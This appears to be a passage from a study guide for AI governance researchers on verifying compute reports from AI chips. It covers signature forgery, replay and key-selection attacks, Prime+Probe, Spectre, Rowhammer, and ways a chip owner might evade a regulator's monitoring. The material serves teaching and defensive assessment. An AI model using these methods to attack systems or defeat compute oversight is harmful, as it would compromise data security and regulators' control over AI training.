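The cases are most useful for the second of the four questions, what must be assumed. A reader who knows the case of the gearbox box is likely to ask what a signed measurement actually measured. A few cases also show how to design a test. In 2014, the British government accused a terrorism suspect of tampering with his electronic ankle tag. Anderson and a materials scientist suspected that the fixing had cracked through ordinary wear, so a court had them and a student wear tags. Anderson's broke when he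 caught it on a radiator, and his colleague's broke after a game of football. The supplier claimed that its material did not fatigue, but a test on a broken piece showed that it did, and the suspect eventually went free.

A reader can follow all of this and still misidentify the weak point in the next case. They can't check their judgment against the book, because its chapters end with open research problems rather than exercises with answers. A partial remedy is to read how a system works, write down how it might fail, and only then read what happened. Anderson did this with his 1998 tachograph report and found nine years later that he had mostly been right. But readers can only test themselves this way on failures that Anderson chose to describe. He compares security engineers to doctors, who need to study but also to work on hundreds of cases with experienced colleagues.

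The book also came out before confidential computing on GPUs. It mentions protected areas in ordinary processors, such as Intel's SGX, but someone assessing a claim about an AI chip needs something newer. MIRI's June 2026 study of trusted execution environments is a good supplement, and so is Tee and Happel's paper, for its warning about physical attacks on Nvidia's attestation keys.

Cambridge lecturers still assign the book, though not always the chapters that matter most here. Khachaturov's *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools* consisted of four optional lectures in February and March 2026, meant to supplement a first-year course. It recommended chapters 1, 2, 3, 25, 27 and 28, along with newer papers on attacks against AI systems and the security of AI-written code. Only chapters 2 and 28 are among the nine above. The lectures had no supervisions, the small-group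 sessions where Cambridge students go over their work. Anderson mentions that three of his colleagues ran a separate course that taught graduate students to reverse engineer chips.

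## Applied cryptography textbooks and exercises

Anderson's book covers cryptography mainly in one chapter, which does not explain exactly what a compute meter's signature would establish. To learn this, people usually use one of three textbooks or Cryptopals, a free set of programming exercises.

*A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2023), the largest of the textbooks, is free. Its 23 chapters range from basic encryption to computations that several parties carry out jointly on secret data. In the preface to a 2016 draft, Boneh and Shoup explain that beginners can skip the detailed proofs on a first reading because a short account of the idea follows every theorem. Appendices cover the basic algebra and probability.

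*Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (Katz and Lindell, 2025) is a rigorous course in definitions, assumptions and proofs. In the preface to an earlier edition, Katz and Lindell recommend it for self-study, especially for new graduate students, and expect readers to have taken courses in algorithms and discrete mathematics. The book has a chapter on signatures but none devoted to zero-knowledge proofs, which Boneh and Shoup cover in chapters 19 and 20.

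*Serious Cryptography, 2nd Edition* (Aumasson, 2024) is much quicker to read and has a list price of $59.99. In a review for IEEE Cipher, Dietrich (2024) compares its style to Cliff Notes, the American study guides, with pointers to fuller treatments. The publisher promises that readers will learn to ask vendors the right questions, which is close to what a governance researcher needs.

Cryptopals has eight sets of exercises in which learners build a piece of cryptography and then break it. According to Cryptopals' *Welcome to the challenges*, learners need to program well in any one language, but they need no knowledge of cryptography and no more mathematics than a 14-year-old knows. Maciej Ceglowski, a web programmer, reports in Pinboard's *The Matasano Crypto Challenges* (2013) that the original 48 exercises took him about three weeks of fairly intensive work.

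| Work | Current version | Needed beforehand | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh and Shoup | 0.6, January 2023 | Ease with mathematical notation | Over 70 hours |
| Katz and Lindell | Revised third edition, 2025 | Algorithms, discrete mathematics | 64 hours |
| Aumasson | Second edition, October 2024 | Some mathematics and code | 10 hours 44 minutes |
| Cryptopals | Eight sets | Programming skill | Three weeks for 48 exercises |

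The times for the first two books are guesses that assume ten pages an hour and no exercises. A governance researcher can read a few chapters instead of a whole book. In the 2016 draft of Boneh and Shoup's book, the chapter on signatures is 53 pages and the chapter on identification protocols is 25, so reading both would take about eight hours at the same rate.

Time on Cryptopals varies more. Cryptopals' *Crypto Challenge Set 1* says most exercises in the set should take a couple of minutes, but that "Alex", apparently one of the site's authors, took two weeks to finish it. Learners who get stuck can watch Sohl's videos of himself solving each exercise, which he introduces in *Announcing NCC Group's Cryptopals Guided Tour!* (2021).

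### Forgery as a game

Boneh and Shoup argue that testing cannot show that a cryptosystem is secure, since a single error can ruin it and no amount of unit testing will reveal the flaw. Cryptographers instead define what an attack would be and try to prove that no feasible attack works. They usually write the definition as a game between a challenger, who runs the system, and an attacker. For signatures it goes like this:

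1. The challenger generates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures, and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on any messages they like. They can choose each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
3. The attacker produces a message and a signature. They win if the signature passes the check and they never asked for a signature on that message in step 2.

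A signature scheme is secure if, for every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power,

$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here *n* is the security parameter, which roughly sets the key length, and negl(*n*) shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of *n*. The online notes *Signatures* give the standard name for this property, existential unforgeability against chosen message attacks.

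The game favors the attacker by letting them obtain as many genuine signatures as they can handle and by counting any new signed message as a win, even gibberish. Lecture slides from TU Graz rank the attacker's possible goals from hardest to easiest: stealing the secret key, forging a signature on a particular message, and forging a signature on any message at all. A scheme that prevents the easiest of these also prevents the other two.

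An attacker can win this game against the simplest version of RSA, a widely used signature method. Its public key is a pair of numbers, *N* and *e*, and its secret key is a number *d*. The signature on a message *m* is the remainder when *m*<sup>*d*</sup> is divided by *N*. To check a signature *s*, anyone can raise it to the power *e*, divide by *N*, and see whether the remainder is *m*.

Suppose the challenger refuses to sign one harmful message *m*. The attacker picks a random number *r* and asks for a signature on *m* × *r*<sup>*e*</sup>, which looks like noise. Because raising to the power *d* undoes raising to the power *e*, the challenger returns

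$$(m \, r^{e})^{d} = m^{d} \, r \pmod N$$

The attacker divides by *r* and gets a valid signature on *m*, which the challenger never saw. pwn.college's *Digital Signature* (2025), a module for a university course, includes this type of forgery as an exercise. Real systems prevent such forgeries by signing a padded hash of the message. A hash is a short fingerprint of the message that doesn't preserve multiplication.

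### What an unforgeable signature leaves open

The rules of the game require the challenger to keep the secret key, but a chip's owner doesn't have to follow them. Finding out whether the owner can extract the key takes a hardware laboratory. Another problem with keys can be studied without a laboratory. The attacker receives a fixed public key in step 1, so the definition doesn't cover an attacker who starts with somebody else's signature and then makes up a public key to fit it.

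Let's Encrypt, a service that issues certificates for websites, had this weakness in 2015. As Wong explains, an attacker could take over an account that the service had already approved by creating a new key pair that matched an existing signature. Andrew Ayer's *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt* (2015) describes a trivial version in which the attacker sets *e* to 1. The check then only tests whether *s* and *m* leave the same remainder when divided by *N*, so the attacker can choose *N* to be *s* − *m*, provided that this is larger than *m*. Some RSA software accepts such a key. Cryptopals' *Duplicate-Signature Key Selection in ECDSA (and RSA)* has learners build less obvious versions for both kinds of signature.

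For a compute report, this means the regulator must know which key belongs to which chip before any report arrives, for example through a certificate from the manufacturer. If owners could register keys afterwards, one could take a report from someone else's idle chip, invent a key that fits the report, and submit it as their own.

The definition also doesn't require messages to be true. The TU Graz slides state that the definition gives messages no meaning. In step 2, the attacker can get any message signed, and this doesn't count as an attack. A scheme can therefore meet the definition even if the chip's firmware sends the signing module a false total.

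The definition also doesn't cover replay, which means resending an old signed message. Step 3 rules out messages that the attacker has already had signed, so resending one can't win the game. In the formal version in slides from the University of Oxford, this exclusion is just *m*\* ∉ *Q*, where *Q* is the set of messages already signed. Readers can easily miss it, although replay is probably the simplest way to cheat with a signed report.

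### A signed compute report, step by step

O'Gara and colleagues give workload size and hours of operation as examples of what a chip might measure for a regulator. They also mention a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the compute meter's legal limit is that threshold and a busy chip performs about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a month, a developer would need roughly 100,000 chips working for a month to reach it.

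In the simplest scheme, each chip signs a short message such as "2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations this month". If the key is safe and the regulator knows which chip it belongs to, the signature shows that this chip signed this total at some point, and the owner can't alter the number. But if the chip was mostly idle in January and fully busy in February, the owner can submit January's report again in February, and it will pass every check. Adding the date to the message helps only if the chip has a clock that its owner can't change.

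The usual remedy is a fresh random challenge, as in the location check. At the end of February, the regulator sends the chip a random 128-bit number to sign together with its total. January's report doesn't contain that number, so the regulator rejects it. A valid signature shows that the chip signed the total after the regulator sent the challenge.

The challenge has to be unpredictable as well as new. If the owner could work out February's number in January, they could have the idle chip sign it early and keep the result. Programmers make this mistake easily. Ceglowski used to seed his random number generators with the current time in microseconds and thought this was clever. During the exercises, he wrote a script that guessed the seed in a few seconds. A regulator's software with the same flaw would produce challenges that look random but offer little protection against replay.

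The regulator may also want to know what the chip was doing, which the total doesn't show. The chip can keep a log of its work and sign a hash of the log along with the total and the challenge. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two logs with the same hash. The signed hash therefore commits the owner to one version of the log without handing it over, and the owner can't substitute a cleaner one if the regulator asks for it later. If the log is short or predictable, the chip also needs to mix in some secret random data before hashing, because otherwise the regulator could guess the log's contents and check each guess against the hash.

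A Merkle tree lets the owner prove that one segment belongs to the log without revealing the rest, which a single hash of the whole log would not allow. The chip divides the log into segments and hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains, which it signs. To prove that a segment belongs to the log, the owner reveals the segment and the neighbouring hash at each level. The regulator then recomputes the hashes up to the top and checks that the result matches the signed hash. With about a million segments there are 20 levels, so at 32 bytes per hash the neighbouring hashes take up 640 bytes.

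The commitment protects the log only after the chip signs it. An owner who can edit the log during February can have the chip sign a false version at the end of the month. More frequent commitments leave less time for editing, but they don't help if the chip's software writes false entries.

### How many segments to check

A regulator might check a segment by rerunning the recorded work and comparing the results. It would be far too expensive to do this for the whole log, so the regulator takes a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the regulator checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

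$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^{k}$$

If 1% of segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for a million segments as for a hundred thousand.

For a 95% chance of catching a false segment, the regulator needs roughly 3 divided by *f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of segments that are false. That is about 300 checks if 1% are false and nearly 3,000 if only 0.1% are. With 0.1% false, 300 checks would catch one only about 26% of the time, so a summary that gives the 95% for 300 checks is incomplete without the 1% assumption.

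The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a false segment. If it does so only half the time, and 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of detecting at least one. The owner must sign the commitment before learning which segments the regulator will pick, and the regulator must treat a missing segment as a false one.

The figure is useless if the owner decides what goes into the log. Suppose the developer does its illegal training on chips that log nothing, and keeps a perfect log of everything else. Then *f* is zero, and the regulator catches nothing however many segments it checks. Anderson's truck drivers cheated in the same way when they hid a second set of genuine charts.

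### Shavit's snapshots

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, tries to take the decision about logging away from the owner. Firmware on each chip would occasionally take a snapshot of the neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and store a hash of it. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of chips without inspectors knowing.

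Inspectors then read the stored hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that includes weights with that hash. The inspectors rerun parts of the transcript in a data centre that both sides trust to check whether the recorded data and settings lead from one version of the weights to the next. The hashes don't reveal the weights, which makes the scheme easier for developers to accept.

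The sampling arithmetic applies to chips as well as to log segments. If a developer with 100,000 chips uses 1,000 of them for a hidden run, then 300 randomly chosen chips will include at least one of the 1,000 about 95% of the time. For this to expose the run, each of the 1,000 chips must have taken a snapshot during it. Large training runs are easier to find than small ones, which suits a regulator who mainly cares about large ones.

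Shavit left the problem of checking a transcript partly open. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took it up later in 2023 in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They have the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training, which makes it harder to construct a false history afterwards. They also use the fact that a model temporarily does better on data it has just seen, so an intermediate version of the weights gives some evidence of which data came immediately before it. In their experiments, the checks caught every attack known from earlier work. This is encouraging, but attackers can now design new attacks around the checks. Reruns on GPUs also don't always give the same numbers, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can try to keep the discrepancies in a false history within that tolerance.

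The firmware is a more basic worry, as it was for offline licensing. Better transcript checks won't help if an owner can replace the firmware. I would rank it first among the scheme's weak assumptions and untracked chips second.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

In Shavit's scheme, somebody still has to examine the developer's data. A zero-knowledge proof would in principle avoid this, by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Such proofs have three properties:

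- Completeness: an honest prover with a true statement passes the check.
- Soundness: a cheating prover with a false statement almost always fails.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Schnorr's identification protocol, which Boneh and Shoup cover, is small enough to work through. The prover wants to show that they know a secret number *x*. Everyone knows two other numbers, *g* and *h* = *g*<sup>*x*</sup>, in a form of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work back from *h* to *x*. The prover picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*<sup>*r*</sup>. The verifier replies with a random challenge *c*. The prover sends *z* = *r* + *cx*, and the verifier checks that

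$$g^{z} = t \, h^{c}$$

An honest prover always passes, because both sides equal *g*<sup>*r* + *cx*</sup>. For soundness, suppose someone could answer two different challenges, *c* and *c*′, after sending the same *t*. Subtracting one answer from the other gives

$$x = \frac{z - z'}{c - c'}$$

so that person could calculate *x*. Someone who doesn't know *x* can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, and with 2<sup>128</sup> possible challenges they will almost certainly get a different one. For zero knowledge, notice that the verifier could write a perfectly convincing record of the conversation alone, by choosing *c* and *z* first and calculating *t* from them. A record that anyone can make without *x* can't reveal *x*. This argument assumes that the verifier really does choose *c* at random.

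Much larger proofs of this general kind can cover a neural network. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that those weights turn a given input into a given output. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) took about 20 minutes to prove one run of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. A GPU performs the run itself in under a second, so the proof takes over a thousand times as long, although on different hardware.

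Training is harder to prove. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports a proving time of 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters and 16 images per step. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, for a network hundreds of times smaller than GPT-J. Checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds. Newer systems may well be faster, but proving an entire frontier training run would require a speedup of many orders of magnitude.

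A proof covers only the computation that the developer chose to prove, so even if proofs took little compute to produce, the regulator would still need to account for chips that log nothing.

### Proofs or attacks

Proof-based textbooks are most useful for the first two of the four questions. A security definition lists what the attacker can do and what counts as a win, and a theorem lists its assumptions. Someone who has worked through a few of them can examine an unfamiliar claim by writing down the game, then looking for things the real attacker can do that the game doesn't allow. Boneh and Shoup say that readers who master their framework will be able to apply it to constructions outside the book. This is a claim about their own book, but it at least describes the right skill to aim for.

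Proofs give a poorer sense of how much effort an attack takes. "Negligible" describes how a probability shrinks as keys get longer, so a reader can't tell from it whether an attacker would need a minute or a year to exploit a particular mistake. Cryptopals teaches this much better. Ceglowski already knew that certain habits were weak in principle, but was surprised that he could exploit them within seconds. In at least three exercises, he recovered an entire message just because the system gave different error messages for different failures. He came away with a list of changes to make in his own work, such as making every failed login look the same.

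The exercises also help with the fourth question, because the learner has to run the test. *Set 6*, the last of the original sets, includes recovering a secret key from two signatures made with the same random number. The algebra is nearly the same as in the soundness argument for Schnorr's protocol, where two answers with the same *r* reveal *x*. Reading the proof is enough to learn that the random number must never be reused, but someone who has done the exercise is more likely to ask a chip vendor how the chip generates its random numbers and what happens if the owner resets it.

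Cryptopals learners know from the start that every system they attack is broken, and roughly where, while a governance researcher checking a claim doesn't know whether it has a flaw. The exercises also cover only attacks on software and protocols, so they don't teach how much it costs to extract a key from a chip. The evidence that they teach anything comes mainly from the people who wrote them and from enthusiasts like Ceglowski, who finished. People who gave up in the first set are less likely to write about it.

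A reasonable plan for someone who can program is to read Aumasson for the terms, then Boneh and Shoup's chapters on signatures and identification, and then do the first and sixth sets of Cryptopals, filling in earlier exercises as needed. The exercise on invented public keys is the most relevant to signed reports, but it comes late and builds on code from earlier ones. Two researchers who can't program can still play the forgery game on paper. One designs a reporting scheme, and the other acts as the chip's owner and tries to submit a false total that passes.

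## MIT's open course on secure hardware design

Students in MIT's Secure Hardware Design course (6.5950/6.5951), taught by Professor Mengjia Yan, attack real processors by running programs on the victim's machine. For example, they time memory reads or corrupt data that they have no permission to access. The forgery game does not include such attacks, because its attacker sees only messages, signatures and a public key. Anyone can download the lab handouts and starter code.

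According to MIT's *Secure Hardware Design (Spring 2026)* (2026), the course had two 90-minute lectures a week and eight labs. The labs made up 90% of an undergraduate's grade and 80% of a graduate student's, and students had to complete all eight to pass. Graduate students also earned 10% by leading a discussion of a research paper with a partner. The remaining 10% came from an in-class exam, which was new that year. MIT expects students to know basic computer architecture well and to have experience programming in C. It counts the course as 12 units, which means about 12 hours a week, including three in class, or roughly 170 hours over a 14-week term.

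### What a learner can do alone

MIT's *Looking to use our course materials?* lists the hardware that each lab needs, and MIT's *Secure Hardware Design* rates six of the labs for difficulty. MIT doesn't offer outsiders solutions, access to its machines or help from teaching staff.

| Lab | Difficulty | What a learner needs at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0. C Crash Course | Not rated | Any computer |
| 1. Website Fingerprinting | Easy | Any computer with a browser |
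| 2. Cache Attacks | Hard | A Linux machine with a suitable cache, ideally running two threads per core |
| 3. Spectre | Medium | Most computers, plus a kernel module that MIT has not released |
| 4. Rowhammer | Hard | An old desktop with vulnerable memory |
| 5. ASLR Bypasses | Easy | As for Spectre |
| 6. CPU Fuzzing | Medium | Any computer |
| 7. CPU Verification | Not rated | Any computer |

In lab 5, students locate data hidden by address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses. In lab 6, they write a program that feeds instructions to a processor design to uncover bugs and backdoors.

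A governance researcher with only a laptop can do four of the eight labs, including website fingerprinting, which is mostly in Python and JavaScript. For the Rowhammer lab, MIT suggests buying a refurbished Dell Optiplex 7010, the model it uses.

Someone working alone will probably turn to an AI assistant when they get stuck. MIT allows its students to use generative AI on the labs but warns that overuse may detract from their learning, though this is teachers' advice rather than a research finding. It recommends discussing high-level concepts with these tools rather than asking for solutions. It also says AI agents may struggle with many exercises because the staff tuned the exercises to particular hardware. This is less of an obstacle in lab 1, which runs on almost any computer, so learners who want the practice have to deliberately limit their use of AI there.

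### Reading a secret from a cache

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data the processor has used recently. Reading from the cache is much faster than reading from main memory, so a program can time its own reads to find out whether the data was still in the cache. Programs often share a cache, and one program's data can push out another's.

Prime+Probe uses this to spy on a victim. The cache is divided into sets, each with room for a fixed number of blocks of data. The attacker does the following for each set:

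1. Prime: fill the set with the attacker's own data.
2. Wait while the victim runs.
3. Probe: read the same data again and time it. If the read is slow, the victim has probably used this set and pushed some of the data out.

The attacker sees which parts of the cache the victim used, but not the victim's data. This is enough to reveal a secret if the parts the victim uses depend on it. In one exercise in MIT's *Cache Side Channel Attacks Lab* (2026), the victim runs a function only when a bit of its secret key is 1. The function always uses the same cache set, so students can read the key by watching when that set becomes busy.

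Students first measure how long reads take from each level of the cache and from main memory. They then use Flush+Reload to attack a victim that shares memory with them, before moving on from this simpler method to Prime+Probe. Either attack earns full credit if it works in at least four of five runs.

Much of the difficulty arises because measuring the cache changes its contents. Suppose a set has four places and the attacker fills them with A, B, C and D, in that order. An unrelated program then loads X, which pushes out A, the oldest. If the attacker reads the blocks in the same order, loading A pushes out B, loading B pushes out C, and loading C pushes out D. All four reads are slow, although only one block was missing. Reading in the order D, C, B, A gives only one slow read, for A. Printing a result to the screen during the measurement can also ruin it, because printing uses the cache.

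In the last part, students build a chat program in which two processes communicate only through such timing differences. The same technique matters to a developer who agrees to run a regulator's monitoring software, because even without network access, the software might pass secrets to another program through a shared cache.

### Spectre

A modern processor often predicts what a program will do next and starts that work before it can check the prediction. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache that a Spectre attack uses.

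Suppose a program lets users request an item from a list of 16 and checks that the requested position is on the list. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor starts to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then requests position 5,000, where a secret byte is stored. While the processor waits for the data needed for the check, it predicts that the request is valid and reads the secret. It then uses the secret's value, between 0 and 255, to choose which of 256 entries in a second list to load.

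When the check fails, the processor discards the secret, but the entry it loaded stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 entries. If entry 83 is the fastest to read, the secret is 83.

In the Spectre lab, students first use Flush+Reload on memory shared with the kernel, the core of the operating system. They then make it work under speculative execution, in increasingly hard cases, to read memory that only the kernel should read.

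Spectre is a useful example for anyone who relies on attestation. The attacked program contains the right check, and the attacker doesn't change its code, so an attestation report would correctly identify the approved software throughout the attack. Whether that software can keep a secret also depends on the processor, which a reviewer has to check separately.

### Rowhammer

Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit in a capacitor that gradually loses its charge, so the computer has to refresh it regularly. As Yan explains in *RowHammer* (2025), reading one row of memory enough times can cause errors in nearby rows. An attacker can therefore change data without permission to write to it. This attack, called Rowhammer, is a form of fault injection that needs only software.

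The hard part is finding the right rows. A program uses virtual addresses, which the computer translates into physical addresses and then into positions on the memory chips. Processor makers don't usually publish the second translation. In MIT's *Rowhammer Lab* (2026), students work out part of this translation by timing pairs of reads. Memory is divided into banks, and each bank can serve only one request at a time, so two reads from different rows in the same bank take longer than two reads from different banks.

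Students then fill a victim row with zeros, read two other rows alternately 5 million times, and look for any zero that has become a one. They do this 100 times with each of three pairs of rows. The first pair is the rows directly above and below the victim. The other two pairs keep the row above but replace the row below, one with a distant row and the other with a row in a different bank. MIT asks students to predict which pairs will cause errors, and advises them to run the program without hammering to check that it finds none. This is good practice in designing controls, because a bug in the student's code can look like a successful attack.

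The lab makes Rowhammer look easier than it is, so the time a student takes to flip a bit is not a good estimate of how long a real attack would take. Students in earlier years had so much trouble finding vulnerable rows that the staff now provide the addresses. Students also need physical address information, which Linux has restricted to administrators since 2015, so the staff installed a module that bypasses the restriction.

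The lab's hardware is also old. According to MIT's self-study advice, the staff tested modules of DDR3, an old type of memory, from one generation of machines and found all of them vulnerable to some extent. *ρHammer* (2025) reports that conventional attacks are becoming highly ineffective on recent Intel processors, and presents a method designed to overcome this. TU Graz's *Rowhammer bit flips a decade later* (2026), the abstract of a talk by an ETH Zurich professor, concludes that DRAM is as insecure as it was a decade ago, despite the manufacturers' protections. It adds that independent analysis is becoming too expensive for academics. If so, a new type of memory may have no published attacks only because researchers could not afford to test it.

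The final part of the lab is about error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that the computer can correct errors in the data. Students implement a code that adds 6 check bits to every 16 bits of data. It corrects any single-bit error and detects any two-bit error. Three errors can look like one, however, and the computer then changes the wrong bit and reports success. If a vendor says that error correction protects a compute meter, a reviewer should ask how many simultaneous errors it can correct and how many it can detect.

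### A cache attack without the cache

The website-fingerprinting lab is the easiest attack lab, but the most useful for someone who assesses verification claims. Students build an attack that seems to use the cache, then remove the part that uses the cache and see whether the attack still works.

In MIT's *Website Fingerprinting Lab* (2026), the attacker's program runs in one browser tab and tries to identify the website that the victim opens in another. Browsers deliberately give programs a clock too imprecise to time a single memory read, so the lab uses a method called sweep counting. The program repeatedly reads through a block of data as large as the processor's main shared cache and counts the complete sweeps it makes in a few milliseconds. If the victim's website uses a lot of memory, it pushes the attacker's data out of the cache, which slows the sweeps and lowers the count.

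The program repeats this for five seconds. With a window of 5 milliseconds, this gives 1,000 counts, which rise and fall as the page loads. Students collect 20 traces for each of four websites, which takes about seven minutes. They train a standard machine-learning classifier on 16 traces from each site and test it on the remaining four from each. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. MIT says students should usually reach 80% accuracy easily, and gives full credit above 60%.

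At this point most people would say that the attack works through the cache, because its designers built it around the cache, the explanation makes sense, and the accuracy is high.

In the last part, students delete every memory read from the program's loop, so the program only adds one to a counter and records how far it gets in each window. Students collect new traces, test the classifier again and compare the two results. They then decide whether the original attack really used the cache and, if not, guess what it did use.

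Students should compare the two accuracies cautiously because the test set has only 16 traces. Each trace is worth about 6 percentage points, so a drop from 94% to 81% means the classifier got two more traces wrong. The lab is good at making students doubt an explanation, but it doesn't require them to find the right one. MIT accepts any logical guess about the cause of the drop, because students can't confirm it without a detailed investigation.

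### What caused the signal?

The lab follows *There's Always a Bigger Fish* (2022), which Yan and the lab's co-developer Jack Cook wrote with Drean and another colleague. Shusterman and colleagues presented the original cache attack in *Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel* as a measure of how much of the cache the victim was using. *There's Always a Bigger Fish* checks whether the attack measures that.

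They collected 100 traces from each of 100 websites and trained a neural network to tell the sites apart, so a random guess had a 1% chance of being right. With no memory reads in its loop, their program identified the site 96.6% of the time in Chrome on Linux. Shusterman and colleagues had reported 91.4% for the cache version, but on older software. Cook and colleagues therefore also ran both programs on one machine, and added two types of noise:

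| Condition | With memory reads | Without memory reads |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 78.4% | 95.7% |
| Noise in the cache | 76.2% | 92.6% |
| Extra interrupts | 55.3% | 62.0% |

An interrupt makes a processor core pause its current program to handle an event, such as data arriving from the network. Loading a web page causes many interrupts. Noise in the cache hardly affected the supposed cache attack, while extra interrupts cut its accuracy by 23 percentage points.

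The team then tried to remove other possible causes one after another. Fixing the processor's clock speed lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2%. Putting attacker and victim on separate cores made almost no difference. Moving as many interrupts as possible away from the attacker's core lowered accuracy to 88.2%. Running the two programs in separate virtual machines, which cloud companies use to separate customers, raised it again to 91.6%.

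Finally, Cook and colleagues recorded interrupts inside the operating system and compared them with pauses in a program's execution. Interrupts explained over 99% of pauses longer than 100 nanoseconds. The researchers concluded that interrupts were the main source of the signal in both attacks.

A later study, *Fish and Chips* by Feng, O'Connel and colleagues, reached a different answer. They studied four possible sources: competition for processor time, interrupts, changes in clock speed, and the cache. They first tried to remove all four, and on one desktop processor the accuracy of the version without memory reads fell from 94.3% to 3.1%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. When they then restored one source at a time, each alone was enough for an accuracy of about 95%.

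This is why removing causes one by one can mislead. When any one of several causes is enough to produce an effect, removing one makes little difference, even if it was contributing. Cook and colleagues saw accuracy fall by only 1 point when they fixed the clock speed, but the other sources could have made up for the loss. Their search for pauses couldn't have settled whether clock speed mattered either, because a slower clock reduces the count without pausing the program, and they ran that test with the processor's automatic speed boost turned off. With the boost on, they saw many gaps that they couldn't explain and left for future work.

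Feng and colleagues measured how closely each source tracked the attacker's counts. For the version without memory reads, clock speed had the strongest correlation in the normal set-up, between 0.57 and 0.84 on three processors. For the cache version, cache misses correlated most strongly, between 0.76 and 0.99 ignoring the sign. The original explanation of the cache attack was therefore probably right, at least for the program they tested.

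Cook and colleagues had tested a slightly different program, which counted complete sweeps and never got above about 32 in a window. A 2% slowdown would change such a count by less than one. Feng and colleagues counted individual reads, which preserves small changes. Counting whole sweeps may partly explain why the cache attack looked weak in 2022.

Feng and colleagues also found that the cache could affect a program with no memory reads in its loop, because the processor still has to fetch the program's instructions. On one machine, the victim could push those instructions out of the cache. On another machine with a different cache design, this effect almost disappeared. Their method is limited because correlation doesn't prove cause and the sources influence each other. They also couldn't remove the signal on a third machine, where accuracy was still 71.5%.

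I find the later study more convincing on the cause, mainly because the researchers could make the signal vanish and bring it back. The 2022 paper still makes the important point that an attack can work even if its designer is wrong about why. MIT's handout recommends the 2022 paper to students who want to know why the attack works, so someone studying alone should read both.

A learner with a Linux machine can go beyond the handout by using standard tools to fix the clock speed, run the programs on separate cores and move interrupts. Collecting data for all eight combinations of these settings takes about an hour, at seven minutes each. More traces per website would make small differences easier to trust.

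### Monitoring chips from outside

Suppose a vendor claims that a sensor on a data centre's power cable can tell AI training from ordinary use of a finished model with 95% accuracy. The sensor needs no access to the chips, so it doesn't rely on reports from them that the owner could tamper with. The accuracy figure shows that something in the signal differed between the two types of work during the vendor's test. The difference might have come from the chips' computation, but it might also have come from the cooling fans, or from the time of day if the vendor ran all the training jobs at night.

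The cause of the signal matters because the owner may try to defeat the sensor. If the signal comes from the fans, the owner can run them at a constant speed and lose nothing. If it comes from the computation itself, the owner may have to waste a lot of computing power to hide it. Two sensors with the same accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to evade.

The fingerprinting research suggests how to test this, because its defences resemble what an owner might do to evade detection. Cook and colleagues wrote a browser extension that creates random interrupts, which cut the attack's accuracy from 95.7% to 62.0% and made pages load about 16% more slowly. An owner might accept that slowdown to hide an illegal training run. The researchers also replaced the browser's clock with one that moves forward by random amounts, which cut accuracy from 96.6% to 1.0%. This defence works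 even if nobody knows what causes the signal, because it prevents the attacker from measuring anything precisely. A regulator should similarly ask whether the owner can interfere with the sensor or its clock.

A good test of the power sensor would keep the computation the same while changing the fans, storage and time of day. The testers should then remove all the suspected sources at once and restore them one at a time, as Feng and colleagues did. An independent team with a budget similar to the owner's should also try to disguise training.

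An accurate classifier can also raise more false alarms than true ones when its target is rare. In a harder test, Cook and colleagues added 5,000 websites that the attacker didn't care about. In Chrome on Linux, the classifier correctly identified 95.8% of visits to the 100 sensitive sites and dismissed 99.4% of visits to other sites. If only 10 of every 10,000 visits were to sensitive sites, it would catch nearly all 10 but also raise about 60 false alarms. A regulator looking for rare illegal training runs would have the same problem and would need a second way to check each alarm.

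### From processors to accelerators

Some of these attacks already work on graphics processors, whose memory can have the same basic weakness as a desktop computer's. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on Nvidia GPUs. According to The Hacker News, a malicious user could tamper with other users' data on an A6000, and the researchers reduced an AI model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%.

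The A6000 result doesn't show that someone can falsify a compute meter. To lower a meter's total without detection, an attacker would have to make the right change to one particular number, rather than just damage data that matters to a model. The A6000 is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, while data-centre chips such as the H100 use a different type of memory. A reviewer would need tests on the actual accelerator, with its error correction turned on.

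Side channels also exist on GPUs. Feng and colleagues cite several earlier studies that identified websites through shared GPU resources, and one that used clock speed and power on a wide range of devices. The general lesson that shared hardware can reveal what a program is doing therefore applies well to GPUs. Many details need to be relearned, though, because GPUs have different caches, schedulers and memory. For example, a timing threshold from an Intel processor is useless on a GPU.

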